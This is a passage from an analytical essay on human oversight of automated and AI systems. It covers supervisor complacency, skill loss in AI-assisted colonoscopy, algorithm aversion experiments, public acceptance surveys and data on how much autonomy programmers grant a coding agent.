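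| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. The harm seemed most likely once a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. The radiologist's program is safer in this respect than the programmer's agent, because it marks suspicious spots and leaves the decision to her, while the agent chooses actions and carries them out.

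The evidence for the benefit in routine performance is stronger than the evidence for the harm after a breakdown. The published test statistics imply that 16 experiments measured routine performance but only nine measured performance after a breakdown. The breakdown result has a one-sided p-value of 0.031, so it would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, which doesn't assume a direction in advance. Individual experiments also disagree. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes an experiment with 30 people on a dynamic control task, and reports one of the few results in the meta-analysis in which situation awareness rose with the degree of automation.

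Jamieson and Skraaning, who refer to the same 18 studies in a debate about levels of automation, doubt that anyone can predict from such data how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. This is a good reason not to treat the correlations as measurements of a power station or an AI agent, but a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which also has a plausible cause.

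In the meta-analysis, the automation also failed completely, so people had to take over and do the task by hand. The figures measure how well people take over, and provide little evidence of how often they would notice an AI agent that keeps working but does the wrong thing without any obvious sign.

### Two cases on the road

Researchers have run more realistic tests with cars that steer and brake by themselves. In 2018, Victor and colleagues at Volvo described three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automated car would hit unless the driver intervened.

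Of 76 drivers who faced this situation with reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders kept drivers looking at the road and holding the wheel, but those who hit the object apparently expected the car to deal with it and did not realise in time that it wouldn't.

This result suggests that complacency can involve more than not looking. The drivers' error resembles that of a radiologist who assumes a scan is clear because the software hasn't drawn a box on it. The researchers concluded that engagement means understanding the need for action. A camera that checks where a supervisor is looking may therefore pass people who aren't ready to act.

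The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a plainer case. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit.

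The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. They also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate way to counter what they called automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. Its managers could review recordings of operators in the car, but rarely did.

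Neither case shows how often drivers stop paying attention. The Volvo researchers arranged a single hard event after a long quiet drive, and accident investigators examine only journeys that ended badly. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, studies of ordinary partial automation have produced mixed findings, though some found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on.

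### Losing the skill itself

A supervisor could watch closely and still fail because she has lost the skill to do the job herself. Unlike complacency, lost skill should affect her work even when the system is switched off. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators who didn't practise would lose their skills, but researchers have only recently measured this loss in people who use AI at work.

Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in 2025, using data from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the video image. After that, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

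Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other changes over the same months are harder to exclude, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also much busier, and hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, including the 734 with AI.

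Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% of those without it in the same months and 28.4% in the earlier period, when they had no AI help. If the AI was useful, something else must have lowered the rate, even in examinations where it was on. Doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could equally explain the drop.

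Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to a box appearing around anything suspicious, begun scanning the image less actively, and continued to do so in examinations without the AI. That would be complacency rather than lost skill, and if the AI were withdrawn, it would presumably fade sooner than a lost skill would recover. Following the same doctors for longer without the AI would therefore help to separate the two explanations, as would a comparison with centres that never introduced it.

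Mitchell and colleagues worry more about beginners, who may never acquire the skill if they learn with AI from the start. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. That is unsurprising when a machine is doing part of the task, and it does not show that anyone has lost an ability. The colonoscopy study is better evidence because it tested the doctors without the tool, but it is only a before-and-after comparison.

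### How often should a supervisor look?

Some researchers object that all of this makes supervisors sound negligent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 argument that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They argue that checking a reliable system only occasionally can be the best thing to do. A supervisor who does this will miss some failures or find them late, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was watching too little.

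A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a plant develops faults at a rate of λ per hour, and each fault does damage worth *h* per hour until someone finds it. Each look at the controls costs *c* in time and attention taken from other work. An operator who looks every *T* hours will find a fault *T*/2 hours after it starts, on average. Her total cost per hour is roughly

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). If a look costs 1 unit, an undetected fault costs 200 units an hour and faults occur once an hour, she should look every 6 minutes. If the plant improves until faults occur once in 100 hours, she should look once an hour. The average fault will then go unnoticed for 30 minutes instead of 3. An observer who measured only how fast she found faults would conclude that she had become ten times worse, though she had adjusted exactly as she should.

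Defenders of the concept can accept this and reply that complacency means looking less often than the optimum, which is why the definition at the start of this section refers to the chance and cost of failure. In the example, an operator who looks every two hours instead of every hour is complacent, even if no fault occurs that day. If she looks every hour and still finds a fault 50 minutes after it occurred, the delay is due to bad luck rather than complacency.

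The reply saves the concept but leaves much of the evidence for complacency open to question. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how many failures people detected. To show complacency in this stricter sense, they would have needed to know how often people looked and how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts that comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task, by computing the best pattern of looking and applying it to published results.

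The results don't fully support either side. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. The model also implies that the best monitoring pattern is the same however reliable the automation is, so in that simulation, at least, good automation didn't justify looking less.

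How often a supervisor should look also depends on how much harm an undetected failure does and who suffers it. The plant model assumes that damage builds up until someone stops it. A car can kill a pedestrian within seconds, so a driver can't make up for a missed moment by looking later, and no plausible benefit from watching a television programme would justify what the operator did in Tempe. A supervisor who weighs only her own effort against her own losses may look far less often than the safety of others on the road requires. She also needs to know the failure rate, which she can't learn from a short run of successes. A system that fails once in 1,000 times will usually produce a hundred correct outputs in a row, but one that fails once in 100 times will also do so more than a third of the time.

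### When worse watching does less harm

Suppose an AI system makes a harmful error in 5% of its outputs, and its supervisor catches 70% of them. Its developers then cut the error rate to 0.5%, but the supervisor's attention drifts and her catch rate falls to 20%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Harmful errors | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| After the improvement | 5 | 1 | 4 |

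Uncaught errors fall from 1.5% of outputs to 0.4%, although the supervision has become much worse. They would have fallen even if she had stopped watching altogether, because the improved system makes only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *k* the catch rate, the share of outputs with uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *k*). A better system with no supervisor leaves fewer uncaught errors than the old supervised one whenever its error rate is below the old *e*(1 − *k*), here 1.5%.

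Whether to automate more therefore depends on more than the lumberjack effect. Onnasch and colleagues weigh the benefits of automation that works against the harm from a failure multiplied by its probability. A large drop in the catch rate can be worth accepting if failures become rare enough.

It is not always worth accepting. If the error rate had fallen only to 2%, with the same drop in the catch rate, uncaught errors would have risen slightly, from 1.5% to 1.6%. The improved system may also get more work. At four times the volume, 4 uncaught errors become 16, more than the original 15. The remaining errors may also be worse than the ones removed, especially if the developers fixed the common and minor faults first. If each remaining error does four times as much harm, total harm is again slightly higher than before.

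The supervisor used to stop 35 harmful errors in every 1,000 outputs and now stops only one. Anyone who measured her catch rate on the old system and assumed it still held would expect 1.5 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs from the new one, but the real number is 4.

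## Algorithm aversion: rejecting a system that would help

In the first week after the hospital buys it, the radiologist's program marks a harmless rib as a tumour. She switches it off for good, although its readings are more accurate than hers. This is algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that does better. It is one cause of disuse, and as a result the hospital loses the better results it paid for.

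Distrust is justified when the system is worse than the person at the case in hand. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the program is right on 95% of adult scans but only 70% of children's. A radiologist who is right on 80% of both has good reason to prefer her own reading of a child's scan, but not of an adult's. She may also have information the program lacks, such as that the patient recently had surgery. A preference for humans is therefore not enough to show aversion. Researchers also need to know how well the person and the algorithm each perform, and should give both the same information.

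### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) met both conditions in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well MBA students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw the model's results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

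The model's forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less willing to rely on their own forecasts. The pattern was the same when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their error was nearly twice the model's, and when the human forecaster was a stranger. Across the experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

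The effect isn't always large. The biggest experiment had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had.

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In all four experiments that tested this, people became less confident in the algorithm after seeing it perform. Seeing the human perform lowered their confidence in the human in only one of the four. When people were equally confident in both, most chose the human.

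But some of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. In the biggest experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. Those who had watched it make forecasts expected about 15. Expectations of the human forecaster also halved after practice, from about 17 states to 8, and the actual number was two. On this measure, people learned as much from human mistakes as from the model's. They were right to think less of both forecasters, but they should still have bet on the model.

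### Two percentiles of control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Their 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32% chose the model's. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose the model's.

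A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the allowed adjustment. When people could not make any adjustment, 47% chose the model. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust by either ten or five percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust by only two.

An adjustment of two percentiles is very small compared with an average error of 17.5. Even someone who always adjusted in the right direction would only reduce the error to about 15.5, so people can't have wanted the control mainly to improve accuracy. They also didn't use all of it. Those who could adjust by ten percentiles moved the forecasts by five on average, and those who could adjust by two moved them by 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues inferred that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. They didn't test a limit below two percentiles, so a smaller one might not have worked.

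People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In another experiment with about 2,000 participants, some could use another person's forecasts and others an algorithm's. The option to adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised acceptance from 21% to 41% for the other person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's. When the forecasts were fixed, participants were about twice as willing to accept the algorithm's as the other person's, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of algorithms.

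Control may also improve people's opinion of the system. In a third experiment, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, either as it stood or with adjustments. They then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Part of the difference could be because people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they weren't reminded how poor their own forecasts were.

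The second round of the same experiment also shows what control cost in accuracy.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first round, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, the model alone was significantly more accurate than free adjustment and about as accurate as limited adjustment. Limited control therefore seems to have barely reduced accuracy, while free control made the forecasts somewhat worse.

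Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can reduce the average error even when their adjustments make the forecasts less accurate, because more people then use the model. The errors in the table and the choices in the first experiment can be combined to give a rough illustration. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, the error falls to 19.5. If those 76% could adjust freely, it would still be only 21.3. Requiring everyone to use the model unchanged would lower it to 18.2, but people who had to do this were less satisfied.

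The result about acceptance may apply better to the programmer and his AI agent than the result about accuracy. In these experiments, limiting what people could change protected good forecasts from bad adjustments. The programmer's veto is meant to stop bad commands, so a narrow veto could make him willing to use the agent while doing little to protect his files. The participants also had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may help when forecasters do have such information, and that they did not test professional forecasters.

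### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of other people. The researchers measured the weight each person gave the advice as

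(second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

People moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed that a man weighed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The man weighed 164 pounds, so moving further made the guesses more accurate. The gaps were similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs or predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

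People can prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still give its advice too little weight, as they did here. Averaging one's own guess with that of one random person gives the other person's guess a weight of 0.5. The algorithm's advice pooled the guesses of 415 people, so it should have received more weight than that.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results also chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that later researchers often cite Dietvorst's 2015 experiments as evidence of a general aversion, although those experiments show how people react after seeing an algorithm err.

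Willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it replaces. People tend to give anyone's advice less weight than it deserves. When Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst's airline task without any feedback on performance, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly if the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Both findings suggest that the radiologist will be harder to persuade than her patients, since she is an expert and would be weighing the program against her own reading.

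Finally, the experiments measured different decisions. Dietvorst's participants in 2015 had to hand over all their forecasts or none, whereas Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the algorithm's. The 2016 experiments included a group that saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked. Their forecasts ended up about 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for participants who had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, and who made their own without seeing the model's. Someone who would never hand over a decision may still let the system's output influence it a great deal.

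Recent meta-analyses find that aversion also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) covers 163 studies and expresses preferences as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) only when they both thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people prefer AI for fraud detection but want a human for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Research summarised in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that high stakes also increase aversion.

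*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results on consumers and reports a small average aversion (*d* = −0.21). The aversion has shrunk towards zero in recent years, mainly in people's judgements of competence, and is weaker in more realistic experiments. The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Consumers reacted worst to them, but in the broader set of studies people appreciated robots more than disembodied algorithms. Neither average measures how often people reject a system that would help them, because people may be right to prefer a human, for example as a therapist.

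In a preregistered experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct. They did not systematically favour economists' answers over chatbots' answers. This fits the pattern, since they judged individual answers rather than choosing which source to depend on.

### False alarms and silence

False alarms lead to disuse in a similar way, because operators see the mistake. *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes between acting on an alarm when it sounds and relying on its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. False alarms give operators a reason to stop acting on the alarm, and missed faults give them a reason to stop relying on its silence.

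Designers usually have to trade one against the other. Suppose one case in 100 contains a fault, and the designer can make the alarm sensitive or strict.

| Setting | Faults that set it off | Harmless cases that set it off | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a fault when it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 38% | 0.4% |

The sensitive alarm would be safer if operators always acted on it. But if they ignore half of its alarms and act on all of the strict one's, they will find 45 faults in 100 with the sensitive alarm and 60 with the strict one. Ignoring the sensitive alarm can be reasonable, because only about one in 12 of its alarms is real and each check takes effort. But when a fault could kill someone, ignoring it is a serious mistake, even though operators who do so will be right about 11 times out of 12.

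Responding to alarms and relying on silence aren't fully separate in practice. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms weakened both, perhaps because people came to doubt the whole system. When an operator double-checks a silent system because it gives too many false alarms, the doubt is misplaced, since a sensitive alarm is most trustworthy when it is silent.

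### Advice that gets partial weight

People can also adopt a system and use it poorly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

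The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image and so partly repeated each other. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI rather than both.

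A radiologist who gives an AI's evidence too little weight can still be misled when it is wrong, so this finding is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Suppose her own reading puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and the AI's output is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The correct odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, she multiplies by 4 (the square root of 16) and ends at 50%. She has then used the AI too little if the patient is ill, but if the patient is healthy, an experimenter will record the same half weight as wrong advice moving her from a fairly confident correct reading to 50%.

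*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks where people decided between options. Tasks where they created something, such as a text, looked more promising, but few of the experiments covered them.

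The better of the two is a demanding standard, because a hospital often doesn't know in advance which will be better. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models. Still, the physicians who did worse with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone fit the pattern.

### Before and after adoption

These results suggest that people may underuse systems before they adopt them and overrely on them afterwards. People deciding whether to buy a system look for its mistakes, but after months of mostly seeing it work, they check it less. The people who adopt a system may also be those who trusted it most to begin with, in which case users would overrely more than non-users even if adopting the system hadn't changed how much anyone trusted it.

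The experiments don't fit such a simple sequence. Dietvorst's participants in 2015 were most willing to choose the model before they had any experience of it. In the 2016 experiments, after people had used the model and learned how far off their forecasts were, most chose to mix in their own judgement again, and those who did so freely made the forecasts worse. Agarwal's radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions they were shown, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong suggestions from a system they had only just started using.

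How much people rely on a system may depend more on whether they see its mistakes than on whether they have adopted it. Participants in Dietvorst's 2015 study learned the true answer after every practice forecast, so they saw every error. A supervisor who misses an error may never find out about it, and will count it as a success. If visibility does matter more, disuse should be common where errors are easy to see, as with false alarms, and overreliance should be common where they stay hidden, as when an AI agent makes a subtly wrong edit that nobody discovers for weeks.

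A direct test of the conjecture would follow the same people from before they chose a system into months of ordinary use, and measure at both times how often they accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. None of these experiments did that. The Polish colonoscopy study compared doctors' work before and after AI was introduced, but only in examinations done without it, so the study can't show whether the doctors had begun to accept the AI's mistakes.

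## What makes organisations and the public accept an autonomous system

People in the forecasting experiments chose whether to use a model. The radiologist may not have had that choice, because her hospital's managers bought the program, and the patients whose scans it reads may never hear of it. An autonomous system therefore needs the acceptance of its users, the organisation that deploys it and, at least in the long run, the people its errors can hurt.

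### What each party needs

Suppose the programmer's agent deletes a table of customer records. He wants to stop it before it deletes anything else, and to get the table back. His company wants to know how often this is likely to happen, so it needs a record of how the agent performs on similar work. It also needs logs of what the agent did and who approved it, because a regulator or a court may ask for them. The customers can't stop the agent or read its logs, so they need someone to be accountable for the loss.

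Each party can do without some of these things if the others are good enough. A programmer who lets an agent work on a copy of the code, with backups, may not care much about the agent's record, since he would lose only time if it made an error. Airline passengers cannot switch off the autopilot, but flying has a long safety record and they can sue the airline.

A human supervisor seems to supply most of what organisations and the public need to accept an autonomous system. She can stop the system, notice and record its errors, and take the blame. The protection she gives depends on the share of errors she catches, but she can take the blame even if she catches none.

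### What the Swiss public wanted in 2022 and 2023

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and 1,488 in mid-2023, after it. They weighted both samples to match the population. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions that might affect them: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, choosing job applicants to interview, diagnosing a patient, discontinuing a therapy and releasing a prisoner.

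Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share of "definitely acceptable" answers fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Respondents also chose the way they thought was best to make each decision.

| Best way to make the decision | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
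| Human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for some human role was already about 90% in 2022, so it had little room to grow. Support for keeping AI out altogether rose, while support for letting AI decide under a human check fell. The other changes in preferences were not statistically significant. By 2023, about two-thirds of answers favoured a human making the decision, with or without AI advice. A company that promises that a person will check its AI's decisions is offering less human control than most of these respondents wanted.

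How much human involvement they wanted depended heavily on the decision. In 2023, about 40% wanted only humans involved in the weightiest cases, such as releasing a prisoner, and only about 3% would let an AI discontinue a therapy without human oversight. The fall in acceptance was significant among women for five of the seven decisions but among men only for loans, and university graduates' views stayed fairly stable.

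The spread of generative AI may have caused the shift, but other events in the 17 months between the two dates could also explain it. Respondents may also have understood the question differently the second time. Baumann and colleagues asked them to think of AI systems "in use today", which by 2023 included chatbots that sometimes make things up.

Respondents had no information about how often the AI, or a human, would get these decisions wrong. The second option in the table also described a person who always checks and intervenes when necessary, so people who chose it were endorsing effective oversight. The experiments on complacency give reason to doubt that oversight would be this reliable in practice.

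### Does human involvement raise trust?

For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 online participants to read about two decisions, a meal plan and a prison sentence, and rate how much they trusted the process. In some descriptions an AI model made the decision alone, and in others a person made it with the model's help. The descriptions also varied at random in what they revealed about the model.

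Participants trusted the process more when it was possible to see how the model reached its answer, and when information about its training and testing was available. On three of the four measures of trust, the effect of having a human decide depended on whether data scientists or automated software had built the model, and on whether the model's confidence was visible.

In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries to compare pairs of fictional products, such as a driverless truck and a driverless bus. Participants could explain which they would trust more, and from almost 3,000 written answers Inie identified four lines of reasoning, one of which she calls "human favoritism". Such answers can show that a reason exists, but they are poor evidence of how many people hold it or whether it would change what they do.

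Survey attitudes towards imagined systems are an uncertain guide to what people will use. About 45% of Baumann's 2023 respondents had tried ChatGPT, and 15% used it regularly, although the sample as a whole was less accepting of AI than the previous one. Someone can use a chatbot to draft a letter and still object to an AI deciding who leaves prison.

Dietvorst's experiments are the better evidence that control changes what people do. Many more people chose a model once they could adjust its forecasts themselves. But a patient gains no control when she hears that a radiologist can overrule the program, and she has to trust the radiologist as well. She may also have no choice that researchers could observe, because nobody asks her before the program reads her scan.

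### How much freedom users give a coding agent

The data on what users do is much better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, many of them in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks something or is stopped.

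Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. New users review each action and can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still oversee the agent, because they wouldn't interrupt more often if they had stopped watching.

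The figures fit that explanation, but they show how often users interrupted Claude rather than how reliably they caught harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users let through. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

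The rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who the experienced users are. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing from the start to switch off the prompts. Anthropic also mentions that some users may just have been changing a default setting that had never suited them.

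Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If difficulty alone determined how closely people supervised agents, human involvement would be higher on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

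Of these actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably lower. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the result to see if it works. Users might be slower to stop requiring approvals in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

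### Are users holding agents back?

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If this is right, the overhang is a large-scale case of disuse.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one in 1,000 turns exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It didn't jump when new models came out, but rose smoothly, which suggests that the models could already have worked for longer and that something other than their ability had been limiting them.

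It's hard to say what that something was. Users may have grown more trusting or brought bigger projects, and Anthropic kept improving the product. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. A programmer who asks for a small fix gets a short turn however much he trusts the agent, and Claude ends some turns itself to ask a question.

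METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic also compares these turns with that estimate, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran. A fast agent could finish a task that takes a person five hours within a 45-minute turn.

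The 50% success rate is a bigger problem for the comparison, because most people want better odds before they leave an agent alone with their files. If the chance of success halves with every five hours of task length, a user who wants a 95% chance of success should hand over only tasks of about 22 minutes or less. That user would be right to use far less than the model's headline capability.

Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom evidently didn't ruin the results. But if staff intervened less because the agent needed less help, their reliance on it kept up with its capability, which is roughly the opposite of an overhang.

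Anthropic may still be right about many users, particularly cautious beginners. But demonstrating disuse requires evidence that more autonomy would have improved the outcome. A study could test this by randomly assigning similar tasks to different approval settings and measuring both the work completed and the damage done. Anthropic's data don't include such a comparison, and the company has a commercial interest in customers delegating more.

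### What holds organisations back

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, analysed 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting, and interviewed 20 development teams. Three of the project's four leaders work at the University of California, Berkeley, and the fourth works at IBM. Some of the other researchers work at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and technology companies contributed funding.

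Most of these agents had little freedom. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data and write reports for an engineer. Many teams first deployed to their own employees, because errors there did less harm and experts were close by.

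When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38% of developers put technical performance, including reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. These figures may understate the importance of legal worries, because the respondents were developers and most of the analysis covers systems that had already reached users. Those systems would not include projects that a company's lawyers had stopped.

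People oversee these systems partly because many of the organisations that deploy them do not know how often they fail. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no standard set of test tasks with known answers. Of the 31 systems with information on evaluation methods, 74% used people to check outputs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to test them thoroughly, because an agent can take so many different sequences of actions.

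Human review also costs money. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that organisations choose a reliability target and then work out how much human review an agent needs to reach it. Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

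A rough calculation shows how such a gap could arise. Suppose an agent gets 60 tasks in 100 right and the company wants 76. Reviewers then have to find and repair 16 errors. If they pick tasks at random, 40% of the tasks they open will contain an error, so they need to review 40. If the agent's failures are easier to predict, so that 54% of the tasks they open contain an error, they need to review about 30.

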